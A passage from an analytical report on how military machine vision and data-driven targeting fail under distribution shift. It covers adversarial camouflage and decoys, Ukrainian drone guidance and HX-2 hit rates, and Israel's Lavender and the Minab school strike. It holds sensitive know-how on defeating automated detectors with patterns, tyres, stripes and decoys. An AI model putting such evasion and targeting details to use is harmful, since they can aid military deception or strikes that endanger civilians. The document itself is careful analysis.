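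The effect of dirt is harder to judge. The closest of these experiments to mud on a vehicle is in *FCA*, which hid part of the simulated car. At close range the pattern still worked in at least 92% of cases. At simulated distances of 5 and 10, its success rate fell to between 62% and 79%, compared with averages of about 91% and 81% for an unobstructed car. Simpler patterns, which are easier to put on a real vehicle, also tend to be weaker. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that they are less effective against overhead detectors than unconstrained patterns, which are highly effective.

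### What the defender can restore

An obvious defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own model, add the altered pictures to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain the model. *RAUCA* recommends this defence against the pattern it presents.

The clearest measured recovery after retraining was against a simpler attack, on radar. Paint doesn't hide a vehicle from radar, but a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends the pulse straight back, can cover it with a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues simulated one-foot reflectors on vehicles from the MSTAR radar images. The detector's average precision across vehicle types fell from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered elsewhere in the scene had no effect. Retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. This was an easy case because the reflector was always in the middle of the vehicle,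 and a large enough one could presumably hide the whole vehicle. But a row of unexplained bright spots would attract an analyst's attention.

Retraining helps only after someone has noticed the attack. RAND compares the problem to the radar contest of the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment and the advantage went to whoever reacted faster. A software update may take days or weeks to develop and hours to install, but discovering that a detector is missing objects depends on spot checks and luck.

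Some defences reduce accuracy more than they protect it. RAND tried splitting the training data to build three separate models, so that a spare would be ready if the enemy stole one. Each model had less data and was weaker, and under attack accuracy fell to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before the model receives them made attacks much less effective but reduced normal accuracy by 20%. RAND thinks it more promising to run detectors on the same image at several sizes, because a pattern that fools a detector at one size will probably fail at another. *PatchCleanser* (2021) offers a mathematical guarantee against patches, but only for models that give a whole image one label, not for detectors that search a scene.

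A second sensor may help more than any change to the model. RAND expects that combining camera, radar and intercepted radio would probably defeat a printed pattern, though it didn't measure this. In the boat test, a patched vessel that went undetected on camera still left a radar track. A track without a matching camera detection would trigger an alert, which wouldn't identify the boat but would give someone a reason to look.

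Several sensors can still fail together. RAND cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, even though it had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times, and each change erased the record of her movement. RAND judges that two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a simple majority vote wouldn't have been safe.

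### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the best-known story of an improvised disguise in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA was developing a robot that could detect approaching people. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* identifies the programme as Squad X. Engineers spent six days training the robot with a group of Marines. Then, according to Business Insider, they put it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected.

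HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* describes how eight Marines all fooled a system that had learned to detect people walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked holding branches from a fir tree. The system's training had included no somersaults or moving boxes, so these were out-of-distribution inputs.

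The Marines needed to know roughly what the training data contained, and they had spent six days helping to produce it. They didn't need a copy of the model, a substitute for it or a printer. A human guard would have caught them at once, and computed patterns also tend to be conspicuous, so both methods rely on no person watching. The story is weak evidence, though, because it is an anecdote told to Scharre about one experimental system, with no published error rates.

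Tests also suggest that simple methods can compete with computed ones. Ordinary camouflage did about as well as the CAMOU pattern in the re-test described above. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for software that identifies speakers in intercepted radio messages. The software was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A sophisticated computed attack reduced this to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and slightly lowering the sampling rate, which a listener wouldn't notice, reduced it to 32%. This somewhat overstates the advantage of the simple tricks, because the computed attack was designed for transcription software. But simple tricks are cheap enough to try in large numbers, as soldiers in Ukraine have done with striped trucks and tyres on bombers. They are also quick to replace. DARPA's engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data by the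 next morning, but the Marines could have thought of a new trick in another afternoon.

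## How has machine vision held up in Ukraine?

Russian crews put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks to defeat software that searches a drone's video for targets. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about one in 200 of the drones it contracted for that year. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by October 2026 both armies were using AI-powered drones, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

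Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the software performs. A strike drone hits its target only if the launcher, motor, radio, camera and software all work, and most published figures give the number of hits but not the causes of the misses.

### From search to impact

Many Ukrainian strike drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers by watching video from a camera in the nose. Companies sell the vision software as an add-on module that includes a small computer and usually a camera, and fits many kinds of drone. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100, and ZIR System's is about the size of a bar of soap.

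As the drone nears its target, the software searches the video. ZIR trained its model on publicly available data to distinguish objects including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. CSIS reports that drones used to recognise targets from about 300 metres and now do so from 1 kilometre on average in combat. Recognition is much harder at the longer range because the target takes up fewer pixels. If a camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60°, a 7-metre truck seen from the side spans nearly 30 pixels at 300 metres but only about 9 at a kilometre, which leaves little to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one. Even so, a soldier told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the AI can find a target a kilometre away when the pilot may not see it.

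The pilot chooses a target and flips a switch to lock on. In The Fourth Law's system, a red square then appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

Letting the software steer solves two problems. The first is delay. Video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. The second is jamming, the transmission of powerful radio noise on the frequencies the drone and its pilot use. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, far too long for a pilot to steer without video. If the drone has locked on to its target from a kilometre away, it no longer needs the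 radio link.

Following a target is much easier for software than finding one. A model searching for a truck relies on what it learned in training, perhaps from trucks in another country and another season. Once the truck is found, the tracker can compare each frame with the previous one, which shows the same truck with any stripes it has. Distribution shift should therefore cause most of its errors during the search, although the network that redraws the truck's outline after lock-on still depends on its training.

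### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely quoted evidence that the software helps is CSIS's estimate that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right if the initial rate is 20%, but the improvement would be at least sevenfold if it is 10%.

These are estimates from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. CSIS gives no number of flights, and nobody assigned drones to missions at random, so the guided ones may have had easier targets or better crews. The improvement also depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Cheap drones typically succeed on 10% to 15% of missions, but the best pilots manage 30% to 50% without any guidance, so guidance would multiply their success rate by between 1.4 and 2.7. The study also defines a hit loosely,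 as an impact within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular part of a tank.

A guided drone has to get close enough to lock on before it can hit its target, so if 70% of guided drones hit, at least 70% got that close. If unguided drones get that close equally often but only 20% hit, then fewer than a third of those that get close hit their target. That is plausible, given the jammers around valuable targets. But the people CSIS interviewed may have counted only drones that had locked on and left out those that crashed or lost contact on the way.

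The reported savings in drones are consistent with the hit rates. If each drone has a 12% chance of hitting its target, a hit takes eight or nine drones on average, and at 75% it takes one or two. CSIS gives the same numbers, but they probably come from the same people as the hit rates and so don't confirm them.

I would take the direction of the effect as well supported and its size as uncertain.

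### Tyres on bombers

A satellite picture from August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base, about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, with tyres laid across its wings and body. Later pictures showed tyres on other aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare their camera images with stored images of targets. Some observers thought the tyres were armour against small drones.

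The article treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. In September 2024 she said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above with tyres on its wings. This is good evidence that tyres can fool some models, but weaker evidence about the missiles, which may not use that kind of model. The remarks that The War Zone quotes include no test results and no attack that the tyres defeated.

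Moore was mainly concerned about how long it takes to respond. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures themselves and have a model retrained on them. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again.

### Striped trucks

Pictures of Russian trucks painted with white patterns began to spread at the end of May 2026, while Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes zebra stripes and a swirling, leaf-like design on two makes of heavy truck, including the wheels. The paint looks improvised, unlike the patterns in the previous section, which programs compute against a particular detector.

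Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution" for an image classifier. He expects any one design to work only briefly. The developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the design. How much protection the paint gives depends on how fast each side works. If crews repaint every four weeks and retraining takes three, the detector is out of date three quarters of the time. If retraining takes two days, it is out of date 7% of the time.

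Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, replied that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting. Its spokesman wouldn't discuss specifics, so the reply doesn't show whether any drone had missed a striped truck. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) describes the effect as confirmed by experts, but it repeats Humphreys's opinion and adds no measurements.

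There are good reasons to doubt that the stripes help much. People can easily spot them, and Brave1 says a person authorises every strike. Newdick points out that infrared cameras may not register the paint, and RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) also says the outcome depends on whether the drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras. Developers could also train drones to look for the pattern, since no other vehicle on the battlefield would have it.

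A human check doesn't entirely remove the problem. RFE/RL describes the Hornet, an American drone that Ukraine has used since spring 2026. Its software can flag possible targets, the operator picks one, and the drone flies into it. That would let one person oversee several drones at once. The operator would immediately notice a zebra-striped truck if he looked at it, but with several videos to watch, he may look mainly at what the software has flagged.

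A detector that ignores a truck's paint will miss fewer disguised army trucks, but it will probably flag more civilian ones. Military and civilian vehicles share the roads that Ukraine is attacking. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses shouldn't extend what it has learned to school buses.

### Drones that imitate other drones

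Tyres and stripes make a real target look unfamiliar, while decoys make something harmless look like a familiar target. Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, apparently to attract missiles to empty concrete.

Russia's decoy drones are more elaborate. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that Russia has sent along with its armed Shahed drones since 2024. A small foam aircraft reflects little radar, so each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflector and sends them back towards the radar. The echo is strong enough for air defenders to treat the decoy as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in some Russian swarms.

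The evidence on decoys is strongest for their effect on costs. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the attacker did. Ukraine's answer is the Sting, a $2,500 interceptor drone. If a decoy costs close to $10,000, a defender who brings it down with three or fewer Stings spends less than the attacker.

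None of this proves that the decoys fool AI, because a human radar operator who can't tell the echoes apart will also fire at both. Maurin has seen deception work on people. While serving in a command post at Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench, then watched through a drone's thermal camera as two Russian soldiers left a bunker to check it. But he calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". His company, Fog Defence, develops decoys, so he would gain from claiming the opposite, which makes the admission more credible. He expects a model to reject a fake once its training data includes confirmed examples, so a decoy's advantage might last only until the defenders have identified enough of them.

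### The HX-2 in trials and combat

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram attack drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. Helsing says its software can search for a target, find it again after losing it and attack without a continuous radio link, while a person makes the critical decisions. The trial and combat results that journalists have published differ widely.

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, relays reports of a secret German trial in October 2025. The combat figure comes from a Ukrainian document obtained by the German newspaper Die Welt, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. Axios' *U.S. troops test German-made Helsing attack drones in Europe* (2026) first published the results of the 2026 exercise in Lithuania, and Litnarovych's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (2026) repeats them.

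| Setting | Hits | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in Germany, 2025 | 17 of 17 | 100% | 80–100% |
| Combat in Ukraine, 2025 | 5 of 14 | 36% | 13–65% |
| US Army exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 of 17 | 88% | 64–99% |

The last column gives the range of true hit rates that fit each result reasonably well. In Ukraine, the HX-2 hit five targets out of 14, which gives a range of 13% to 65%. A drone with a true hit rate of 13% would hit five or more out of 14 only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true hit rate of 65% would hit five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. There were too few flights to tell whether the HX-2 was very poor or moderately good in Ukraine.

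Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Ukraine and Lithuania, even though their intervals just overlap. If the drone had been equally likely to hit in both places, a difference this large would arise about 7 times in 1,000 (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples). That assumes the flights were independent. If one faulty radio spoiled several of the 14 flights, the combat figure is less informative than it looks.

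So something was probably different in Ukraine. Was it what the camera saw? The reports point to several other causes.

Only 25% of HX-2 drones launched in frontline tests, according to a November 2025 presentation from Germany's Defence Ministry, which Bloomberg reported and Kyiv Post summarised. Militarnyi adds that Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult. If there had been 14 attempted launches in those tests, only three or four drones would have flown, too few to hit five targets. The 25% and the 14 must therefore come from different tests, or else the 14 leaves out failed launches.

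The drones may not have had the AI on board either. According to the presentation, Helsing's drones for Ukraine were supposed to have software for navigating on the way, finding the target by camera and steering the final approach, but they lacked the components for all three. If the 14 drones in the Ukrainian document also lacked them, the 36% doesn't measure machine vision.

Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* reports that the drone's video was unstable and its fixed camera had no zoom. Operators had to fly close to a target to identify it, and lost drones doing so. The article attributes the low hit rate to Russian jamming, whereas Militarnyi says the causes lay mostly in the system itself rather than in Russian air defence. Both could be right, because jamming is a common cause of unstable video and an army can jam a drone without shooting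 at it.

The Lithuanian exercise was also easier in ways unrelated to the imagery. The US Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Helsing was there "in force" with its hardware and software engineers, who could presumably fix faults that would end a mission at the front. The drone had also had months of further development. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) reports that the exercise included jamming and standardised data collection, so it was more than a sales demonstration. But the article also lists smoke, decoys, camouflage and bad weather among the things that could still defeat the drone.

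Helsing disputes the unfavourable reports. Its statement of 19 January 2026 says that the frontline tests succeeded, that the unit involved asked for more than 1,000 additional drones, and that the HX-2 scored at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya (Helsing, 2026). The company told Bloomberg that it didn't know of the presentation, and rejected the claim about failed launches. The German ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document. Defence officials and the company argue that the 5-of-14 result came from an earlier configuration.

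More recent accounts from the front are mixed. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a crew near Pokrovsk that chose a clear day to fly an HX-2 drone. The motor failed to start at first, the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station, and after takeoff, cloud made navigation so difficult that the crew gave up. On a later flight in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The crew's commander said that the software finds targets on its own but can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed, which was also a weakness of Project Maven's models in 2022. He said the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare.

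The same unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's older model, the HF-1, had also done badly at first but had hit more than half its targets in the area after the company improved it. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a UNITED24 Media film in which soldiers from another brigade said that about 80% of launched HX-2s succeeded. That figure leaves out failed launches. If a quarter of drones never left the catapult, for example, 60% of attempts would have succeeded.

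Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their performance in war. By October 2026, an industry source had told Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with the drone in a year. Data from that many flights would narrow the interval to a few percentage points, and a breakdown of failures by cause would settle much of this argument.

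The trials that armies announce leave out the hard part, which is identifying the target. In November 2026 the HX-2 and a rival, Stark's Virtus, passed live-fire tests in Germany, which plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania with attack drones in 2027. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the tests covered the approach to a designated target and the effect of the warhead. The procurement office didn't disclose the number of shots or the hit rates. Even a perfect hit rate would be little evidence of how the drones handle distribution shift, because someone had already picked out the target.

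### Skydio, Anduril and flying without satellites

In Ukraine, the American company Skydio had the most trouble with its radios. Its X2 reconnaissance drone used fixed frequencies to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. Russian jammers cut the drones' communications and shortened their range. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they had warned of this. After more than 30 visits to Ukraine, they produced the X10D, which can resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to the country. The requirements had become outdated much as training data does, although no model was involved.

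Anduril, another American company, also has a poor record. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. A drone can crash for many reasons, so these failures are weak evidence about its software.

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the satellites are so far away and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A jammer 20 kilometres from a drone is 1,000 times closer than a satellite at 20,000 kilometres, so with a similar antenna it needs only a millionth of the power to match the satellite's signal. Spoofing is a subtler attack that transmits false signals to make the drone calculate the wrong position.

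Drones can use machine vision to navigate when satellite signals are jammed. Software can estimate how far a drone has moved by comparing successive camera frames, but small errors add up over a long flight, and the method needs distinct features on the ground. Skydio's version at first worked only below 30 metres and now works up to 300. Ukraine's long-range drones, which have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide, correct their position estimates by comparing the view below with satellite and terrain data loaded before take-off.

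That method brings back the problem of old data, because snow, flooding or shelling can make the ground look different from the stored picture. Low cloud can also hide the ground. A Helsing representative quoted by Rozouvan said that the HX-2 hit every target, some of them moving, over three weeks at a training area in Portugal in September and October 2026, while jammers completely blocked satellite navigation. The result is impressive if the count is right, but it doesn't show how well the HX-2 would perform in Pokrovsk in winter.

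### Signals that armies save for war

Engineers can't record some military signals before a war because their owners don't transmit them. Foreign aircraft, ships and satellites record the frequency, length and rhythm of a radar's pulses whenever they can. Analysts use these recordings to build libraries, and now also to train models, that a receiver uses to identify the radar tracking an aircraft. Armed forces therefore keep some settings of their radars, radios and jammers unused in peacetime, or use them only where nobody can listen. These settings are called war-reserve modes.

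An opponent can save a radar signal for wartime so that it is out-of-distribution for a model trained on peacetime recordings. Suppose a classifier has been trained to recognise a weather radar that sends 300 pulses a second and an air-defence radar that sends 1,000. On the first night of a war, the air-defence radar switches to 350. If the classifier has to choose between the two, it will probably label the signal "weather radar", perhaps with high confidence. Collecting more peacetime data doesn't help, because the opponent controls which signals it transmits in peacetime.

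Armies don't publish which of these modes they have used in Ukraine. After years of fighting, each side has presumably recorded many of the other's signals and can retrain on them, but this doesn't help against an army whose wartime settings nobody has recorded. Using a mode lets the enemy record it, so commanders have a reason to save their best ones for the most important battles, when a wrong identification would do the other side the most harm.

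## What do Gaza and Iran show about data-driven targeting?

Ukraine's drones search live video for their targets, but in Gaza and Iran, Israeli and American forces chose many targets from stored data, such as phone records, old satellite images and database entries that analysts had written years earlier. Such data can mislead an army into striking the wrong place even when every missile, camera and radio works.

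### From records to a target list

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Project Maven began by searching drone video, but the present version is a broader decision-support system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combines enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources. Officers can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. The system can then propose which unit should attack a target, from which direction and with what weapon. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Anthropic's language model Claude scanned and summarised documents for the system.

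Old information can enter targeting at several points. Target lists for fixed sites such as naval bases start from records that analysts have built up over decades. A model that looks for particular people compares them with known examples collected earlier. An estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill may start from a prewar count of residents. Showing everything on one screen can hide how old each piece of information is, because a radar signal from this morning and a ten-year-old description of a building may appear as similar symbols. Agreement between two sources also doesn't confirm that the information is current if both copied the same old record.

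### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Developers had supplied data about known members, and the system searched surveillance data on the rest of the population for people with similar features. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

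The best-known examples of features are changing phones every few months, changing address often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. They come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a machine much like Lavender, but nobody has published Lavender's own features or how much each one counts.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that it had identified about 90% of them correctly, and the army then authorised its use on a large scale. Some officers then spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

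The Israeli military rejects this account and said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' account is detailed, but outsiders can't settle the dispute without access to the system or its test results.

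The 90% figure, if genuine, measures precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly, because the staff sampled only people the system had marked. A sample of 300 would have been large enough, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the staff's standard for a correct mark is doubtful. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as correct. The figure also applied only to the cut-off score in use at the time, and another officer said that the number of marked people kept changing as the army moved the cut-off.

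On 13 October 2023, Israel told more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. By the end of the year, the United Nations estimated that about 1.9 million people, 85% of the population, had fled their homes, so changing address was no longer unusual. Families also lost, shared and replaced their phones. One of the officers told +972 that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and a phone that a militant gives to his brother still carries the militant's history.

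Civilians would therefore have acquired some of the features that had marked militants in peacetime. This is an inference, because nobody has published a measurement of how displacement affected Lavender's scores. It would be an example of concept shift, as described in the first section, because the same pattern of moves and new phones would now more often belong to a civilian.

Even a slight effect from displacement could cause a model to wrongly mark many more men as militants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gaza has 500,000 adult men, of whom 30,000 are militants. A model marks 80% of the militants, or 24,000 men, and 0.57% of the other men, or about 2,700. Nearly 90% of the men it marks are militants, as in the army's check. If displacement raises the 0.57% to 3%, the model wrongly marks 14,100 men, and only 63% of those it marks are militants.

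The developers might have prevented this by retraining the model on wartime data or by having it ignore moves that the army had ordered. +972 doesn't report whether they did. The check came after the first evacuation order, so it might have caught the beginning of the problem, but only if the scores already reflected the new addresses. The model may also miss real militants who go underground and stop using phones, because it then has less data on them.

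### Counting people by their phones

In September 2024, Human Rights Watch published an analysis of four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza. Besides Lavender, these included a tool that used signals between phones and phone masts to estimate how many people had left parts of northern Gaza. Human Rights Watch judged this location data too imprecise for decisions about attacks. It also pointed to the cuts in power and phone service, which could make a phone disappear from the data while its owner stayed at home. Israel had stopped supplying electricity, Gaza's only power plant had run out of fuel within days, and the phone networks failed repeatedly.

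The military hasn't published its formula, but an example using the simplest one shows how the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a district had 5,000 residents and 2,500 active phones before the war, and the masts now register 500 phones. At two people per phone, the formula gives an estimate of 1,000 people remaining, which means 80% have left. But if only one in three of the phones still in the district has both power and a signal, there are 1,500 phones and 3,000 people. If the masts fail, the estimate falls to zero.

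Such errors endanger civilians, because a district that looks empty seems safer to attack. According to the +972 investigation, software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents would count as five if half the neighbourhood was thought to have left. In the district above it would count as two, when the true average was six.

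Even a correct average would be a poor estimate of how many people are in a particular house, because families tend to leave or stay together. A house with ten original residents might be empty, or it might hold all ten and fifteen relatives from the next street. One of the officers told +972 that the model was not connected to reality.

Some of these failures should be easy to notice. If hundreds of phones drop off the network within the same minute, the likely cause is a power cut, since people don't evacuate that quickly. When phone batteries run down over two days, the data looks much more like people leaving, and telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as drone pictures of the streets.

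### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April the county prosecutor revised an earlier Iranian figure of 168 to 156. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported more than 150 deaths, including about 120 children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

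The building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The table combines satellite evidence from a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a U.S. Senate letter of July 2026, and two reports that rely on unnamed American officials. One is Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The other is a US media report of 19 September, apparently Bloomberg's, which the Chinese broadcaster CCTV summarised.

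| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Separate entrances appear in satellite images |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Commercial images show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school |
| Early March 2026 | A first damage assessment indicates that the US was responsible |
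| April 2026 | Investigators submit their report to US Central Command |
| September 2026 | US media report the findings; the Pentagon still hasn't released them |

The analyst entered the 2019 note in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and others. MIDB's replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry.

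The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the play area had already been visible for two years, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the images weren't sharp enough, or perhaps analysts who already had the site on file as a "naval facility" saw what they expected to see.

The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile or in an attack on the compound next door, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is consistent with the school having been on a target list by mistake. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House rejected the report.

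### Humans or AI?

In March, Albergotti reported that people were to blame for the strike. His sources, who included former military officials, said the compound had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. He argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search would have turned up the school. Officials also told the New York Times, which Klare quotes, that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

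No model seems to have misread an image. Maven's recognition accuracy, which Military Times puts at about 60% overall, matters little when the building is already on a target list. But the claim that AI would have avoided the error assumes that someone had set it to check current sources. In the procedure Albergotti describes, people review the targets a day or two before the strike and request a computer comparison of satellite images if they notice an anomaly. The software that might have spotted the school would therefore have run only after a person became suspicious.

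According to CCTV's summary, the Pentagon's investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the files on possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

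CNN's sources describe a different failure. They told Cohen that databases did contain warnings that information about possible targets was badly outdated, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform for developing targets. The September report instead describes people waiting for a warning. The two accounts seem to conflict, but both could be true if they concern different people or different warnings. A program can flag an entry that nobody has reviewed for years much more easily than one that conflicts with a football pitch in a photograph.

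It is unclear whether Maven itself recommended the school as a target. Klare writes that a preliminary assessment by Central Command described a target list generated by AI without adequate human supervision, but he also says AI's role is unknown. A letter from Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to lists of targets selected in advance, which is consistent with Albergotti's account. Maven may simply have drawn on those lists.

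On this evidence, the error began with people, who wrote the record and failed to correct it, but "humans, not AI" is not a full explanation. People then seem to have lost one of the last chances to catch the mistake because they trusted software, and if CNN's sources are right, commanders knowingly gave up another. All of this rests on unnamed officials describing an unpublished review.

### A thousand targets in a day

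The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by Klare. That speed leaves less time to find out which records are wrong.

Suppose that each year 0.5% of the sites in a database change use without anyone updating their entries. After ten years, nearly 5% of the entries would be wrong, or about 49 on a list of 1,000 targets. Careful reviewers who catch nine out of ten errors would miss about five, while hurried reviewers who catch half would miss about 24. These numbers are invented, and many of the changed sites wouldn't be schools, but the example shows how a faster process could lead to more wrong strikes without adding errors to the data.

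A warning based only on age wouldn't help much, because if all 1,000 entries are ten years old, all of them get the warning and it doesn't single out the 49. Commanders who see the same warning on nearly every target will be tempted to dismiss it. That might explain the reported bypass, but it wouldn't excuse it, since the alternative was to check the targets again or strike fewer of them.

The United States also had fewer people to check targets. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian casualties by 90%. Those teams help commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. The Decoder quotes Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, who called targeting a dying career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He saw no excuse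 for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. American doctrine includes an optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind a target, but it isn't clear whether Central Command used it.

### Is an outdated record a distribution shift?

Whether this case counts as a shift under the definitions in the first section depends on what counts as the input. If the input is a current picture of the site, nothing shifted, because coloured walls and a football pitch indicated a school in both 2018 and 2026. If the input is the database entry, the case looks like concept shift, because the same entry once corresponded to a naval facility and later to a school.

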